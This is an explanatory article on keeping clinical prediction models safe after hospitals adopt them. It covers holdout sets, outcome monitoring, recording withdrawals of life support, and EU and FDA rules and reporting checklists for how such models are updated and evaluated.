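Once a hospital has adopted a model, the model influences the hospital's new outcome data. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing some patients at random and not calculating a score for them. Staff treat this holdout set according to best practice without the model, and the developer trains the next version on the results. Patients who had a score but received no treatment are not a substitute, because the score helped determine which patients went untreated.

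The size of the holdout set involves a trade-off. Suppose there are N patients, of whom n are held out. Then

total harm = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

Here k₁ is the average harm to a patient treated without the model, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a patient treated with a model trained on n people. A larger holdout set improves the model for everyone else but leaves more patients without it.

In a hypothetical example with 100,000 patients, 5% have a bad outcome without a model. With a model trained on n patients, the rate is 4% plus 1,000/n percentage points.

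| Patients held out | Bad outcomes among patients with the model | Total bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 4.2% | 4,240 |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 4,190 |
| 20,000 | 4.05% | 4,240 |
| 50,000 | 4.02% | 4,510 |

The best holdout set has 10,000 patients, but any size from 5,000 to 20,000 is nearly as good. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because harm can rise faster when the set is too small. If the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does here, the best size grows with the square root of the population. With 10 million patients it would be 100,000, or 1% of the population instead of 10%. Holdout sets therefore suit a national programme better than a single hospital.

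Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide which women should take aspirin. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the estimated best size was 10,271, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 instead of 8,172). The researchers did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic records to estimate how the score improves with more data.

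Women in the holdout set may lose a benefit for the sake of later patients. The paper's figures imply that roughly 15 to 35 of the 10,271 would develop pre-eclampsia that the score would have helped them avoid. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout set, the whole population gets a less accurate score. They accept that the method is unsuitable where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, and think it is easier to justify for less serious conditions such as tooth decay.

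The objection is weaker when nobody has shown that the model helps. The held-out patients may then lose nothing, and because they were chosen at random, they form a control group. A hospital can compare their outcomes with those of other patients, in effect running a small trial for as long as it uses the model.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, as the population grows, avoidable harm increases more slowly with holdout sets than with naive updating or no updating, provided the hospital updates often enough. They assume that a more accurate score leads to less harm. This assumption is reasonable for aspirin, which doctors give to women at high risk, but false in the radiotherapy example.

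A holdout set removes the model's influence from the data, but not the influence of doctors' beliefs. If doctors withdraw life support from held-out patients who have a sign they believe predicts a poor outcome, those deaths will be as hard to interpret as the deaths in the original records. Doctors may also remember what the model predicted for similar patients, which could affect how they treat the held-out ones. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that separate staff could treat the held-out patients where this is ethically appropriate.

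### What to monitor

A model can do harm while its AUC rises, so a hospital needs to monitor treatment and outcomes as well as accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, a monitoring report could look like this:

| Measure | Before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Slow-growing tumours: patients treated | 100% | 100% |
| Slow-growing tumours: six-month survival | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours: patients treated | 100% | 0% |
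| Fast-growing tumours: six-month survival | 40% | 20% |

The treatment rate gives the earliest warning. Staff could notice within weeks that patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy, but would have to wait at least six months to see the effect on survival. A treatment rate near zero is also a problem because the hospital will learn almost nothing more about whether the treatment would have helped.

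To find such changes, the hospital has to break the figures down by predicted risk, diagnosis, age, sex, ethnicity and other relevant characteristics. But small groups produce false alarms. If true survival is 40%, there is about a 5% chance that four or fewer patients in a group of 20 will survive. A hospital that monitored 40 such groups would expect about two to have survival that low even if nothing had changed.

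Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model costs little but gives weak evidence. A new drug or a change in the mix of patients can improve survival at the same time. A hospital that buys an alert after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year anyway. The alert may also add mild cases to the figures, as in the sepsis example. Comparing the change with that at similar hospitals without the model gives better evidence. If deaths fall by 4 percentage points at the hospital with the model and by 3 at the others, the model probably accounts for about 1 point at most.

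Many studies do not measure outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine learning models for sepsis examined the effects of using them in practice. One was a before-and-after comparison, one was the Thai trial, and the third followed patients at five hospitals without randomisation. The alert in the third study monitored 590,736 patients, and the study compared how 6,877 patients with sepsis fared depending on whether clinicians promptly confirmed the alert. Clinicians may respond faster when a case is clear or the department is quiet, and both could affect survival regardless of the alert.

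### Recording who died after withdrawal, and why

To monitor prognostic models in intensive care, hospitals also need to know which deaths followed the withdrawal of life support. Without that information, a developer can't censor a patient's record when treatment stops, ask experts to review the uncertain cases, or check whether withdrawals become more common after a hospital starts using a model.

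Developers also need to know why doctors withdrew life support. If the patient had refused long-term life support in advance, developers can learn little from the death about the doctors' prognosis. If the doctors relied on a brain scan or a model, developers need to know which, so that they don't count the death as evidence that the scan or model was right.

Clive, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, developed a way to search existing records for deaths that followed the withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy. They used data from two Boston hospital systems, Mass General Brigham and Beth Israel Deaconess. One model searches discharge summaries and diagnosis codes for patients who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. A second identifies which of them died after withdrawal. Both are random forests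 that check whether particular words and codes are present.

The researchers read the records themselves to train and test the models. Of 938 comatose patients, 444 (47.3%) had died after withdrawal. The second model had an AUC of 0.992 on records that were not used to train it but came from the same hospitals. It correctly flagged 212 of 219 deaths after withdrawal and wrongly flagged 13 of 259 other patients.

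It did much worse when trained at one hospital system and tested at the other:

| Trained at | Tested at | AUC | Deaths after withdrawal found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | Mass General Brigham | 0.903 | 31 of 181 (17%) |
| Mass General Brigham | Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.888 | 23 of 38 (61%) |

In the first test, 48% of the patients had died after withdrawal, but the model flagged only 9%. A developer who relied on it would have treated most of these deaths as if the illness alone had caused them. Clive and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in how the hospitals write their notes and to the small Beth Israel training set, which had 94 patients. The records also came from different periods, 2001 to 2012 at Beth Israel and 2013 to 2023 at Mass General Brigham.

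The AUCs were still around 0.9, so the model ranked patients fairly well at the new hospital. Much of the problem may therefore have come from the cut-off for flagging patients, which the researchers did not adjust. A hospital could read a few hundred of its own records to set a suitable cut-off before using the method.

The method identifies patients who died after life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn, but not why it was withdrawn. Its strongest cues include "CMO" (comfort measures only) and "expired". Phrases about the reason, such as "poor prognosis", were less useful. The researchers also excluded summaries of 500 words or fewer, which removed 80% of the notes, so the method may not work on brief records.

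Of the 444 patients, 189 (about 43%) died within three days of admission, although guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before withdrawing treatment because of a poor neurological outlook. Doctors may still have followed the guidelines in some of these cases, because some patients may have refused treatment in advance or had failing organs. To find out, hospitals would need to record the reason for withdrawing treatment when the decision is made. On a short form, doctors could note when treatment stopped, whether the main reason was the neurological prognosis, the patient's wishes or another illness, and which tests or predictions they had used.

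### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's clause on feedback loops, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible", and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

The clause covers only part of the problem. It does not apply to a model that stays the same after release, even if doctors trust the model more with each death it appears to predict correctly. It is less clear whether the clause covers a developer who retrains a model separately and releases it as a new version. The word "biased" could also leave a gap, because the first prediction in the ECMO example started a harmful loop even though it may have been accurate for past patients.

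Article 15 also requires developers to state their system's accuracy, but not to measure how the system changes treatment or whether patients benefit. The Act separately requires developers to look for biases likely to affect health and safety. These could include biases from old treatment decisions in the training data, but looking for them does not measure a treatment's effect.

As of December 2026, the clause does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the high-risk rules still cover medical devices. They apply to AI that is itself a device or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment.

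Even after those dates, the rules will generally apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged prognostic model from 2027 without the clause ever applying.

The rules for medical devices may also change again. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a Commission proposal to move these devices to Section B of Annex I, where products are mostly exempt from the Act's direct requirements. The July regulation moved machinery to Section B but not medical devices.

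### US guidance on monitoring and updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI systems as devices. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers monitor their devices for changes in performance, input data and how people use them. It notes that the clinician who uses a prognostic prediction may not be the one who later sees how the patient fared, so errors can go unnoticed.

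The FDA's draft recommendations are mainly about accuracy. For prognostic tools, the agency suggests following patients over time and analysing survival, calibration or discrimination, all of which compare predictions with recorded outcomes. It also suggests testing whether clinicians perform better with a device than without it. This is closer to measuring benefit, but the main example measures how well clinicians interpret medical images rather than what happens to patients afterwards. The draft lists clinical outcome studies as one possible source of evidence but does not specifically require them for prognostic tools.

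The FDA recommends that study plans explain how researchers will hide a device's output from the people who determine the correct answer. This would help prevent self-fulfilling predictions during testing, but it does not remove the influence of older tests that doctors already use.

The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and the final version would not be either. In October, the agency made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device. Manufacturers must report deaths that a device may have caused, but a death after withdrawal of treatment might not prompt a report, because it would appear to confirm the model's prediction.

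The FDA's final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that changes to an approved device must follow the plan and leave the device safe and effective.

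Safety and effectiveness could include the effects of treatment, but none of the plan's three parts specifically covers how the previous version changed patients' care. A manufacturer that planned to retrain its model every year and check its AUC on the latest records could repeat the ECMO loop without anyone noticing. The manufacturer could instead use the plan to commit to a holdout set, or to comparing treatment rates before each update.

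Regulation can also discourage developers from specifying treatments. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that in the United Kingdom, a risk score that prescribes interventions would fall under medical device rules, so developers offer many scores for information only. Doctors then have to decide how to treat patients with high or low scores.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

In 2024, Gary Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist of what to report in studies of prediction models. Under one item, researchers describe any treatments that patients received and how the analysis handled those treatments, if relevant. For the 100 comatose patients, a developer would report that doctors withdrew treatment from 80 and that the model counted all 80 as deaths, so readers could see where the 4% came from. But TRIPOD+AI does not require the developer to estimate survival under continued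 treatment or to test whether using the model helps patients.

PROBAST+AI, which Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2025, helps reviewers judge a prediction study's quality and risk of bias. Its questions cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A careful reviewer could use the outcome questions to object that the withdrawal of life support had influenced the recorded deaths. But the tool helps reviewers assess whether a study's predictions are trustworthy, not what happens when clinicians act on them. The radiotherapy model could get a good rating because its predictions were accurate for the patients in the original records, who had all received radiotherapy.
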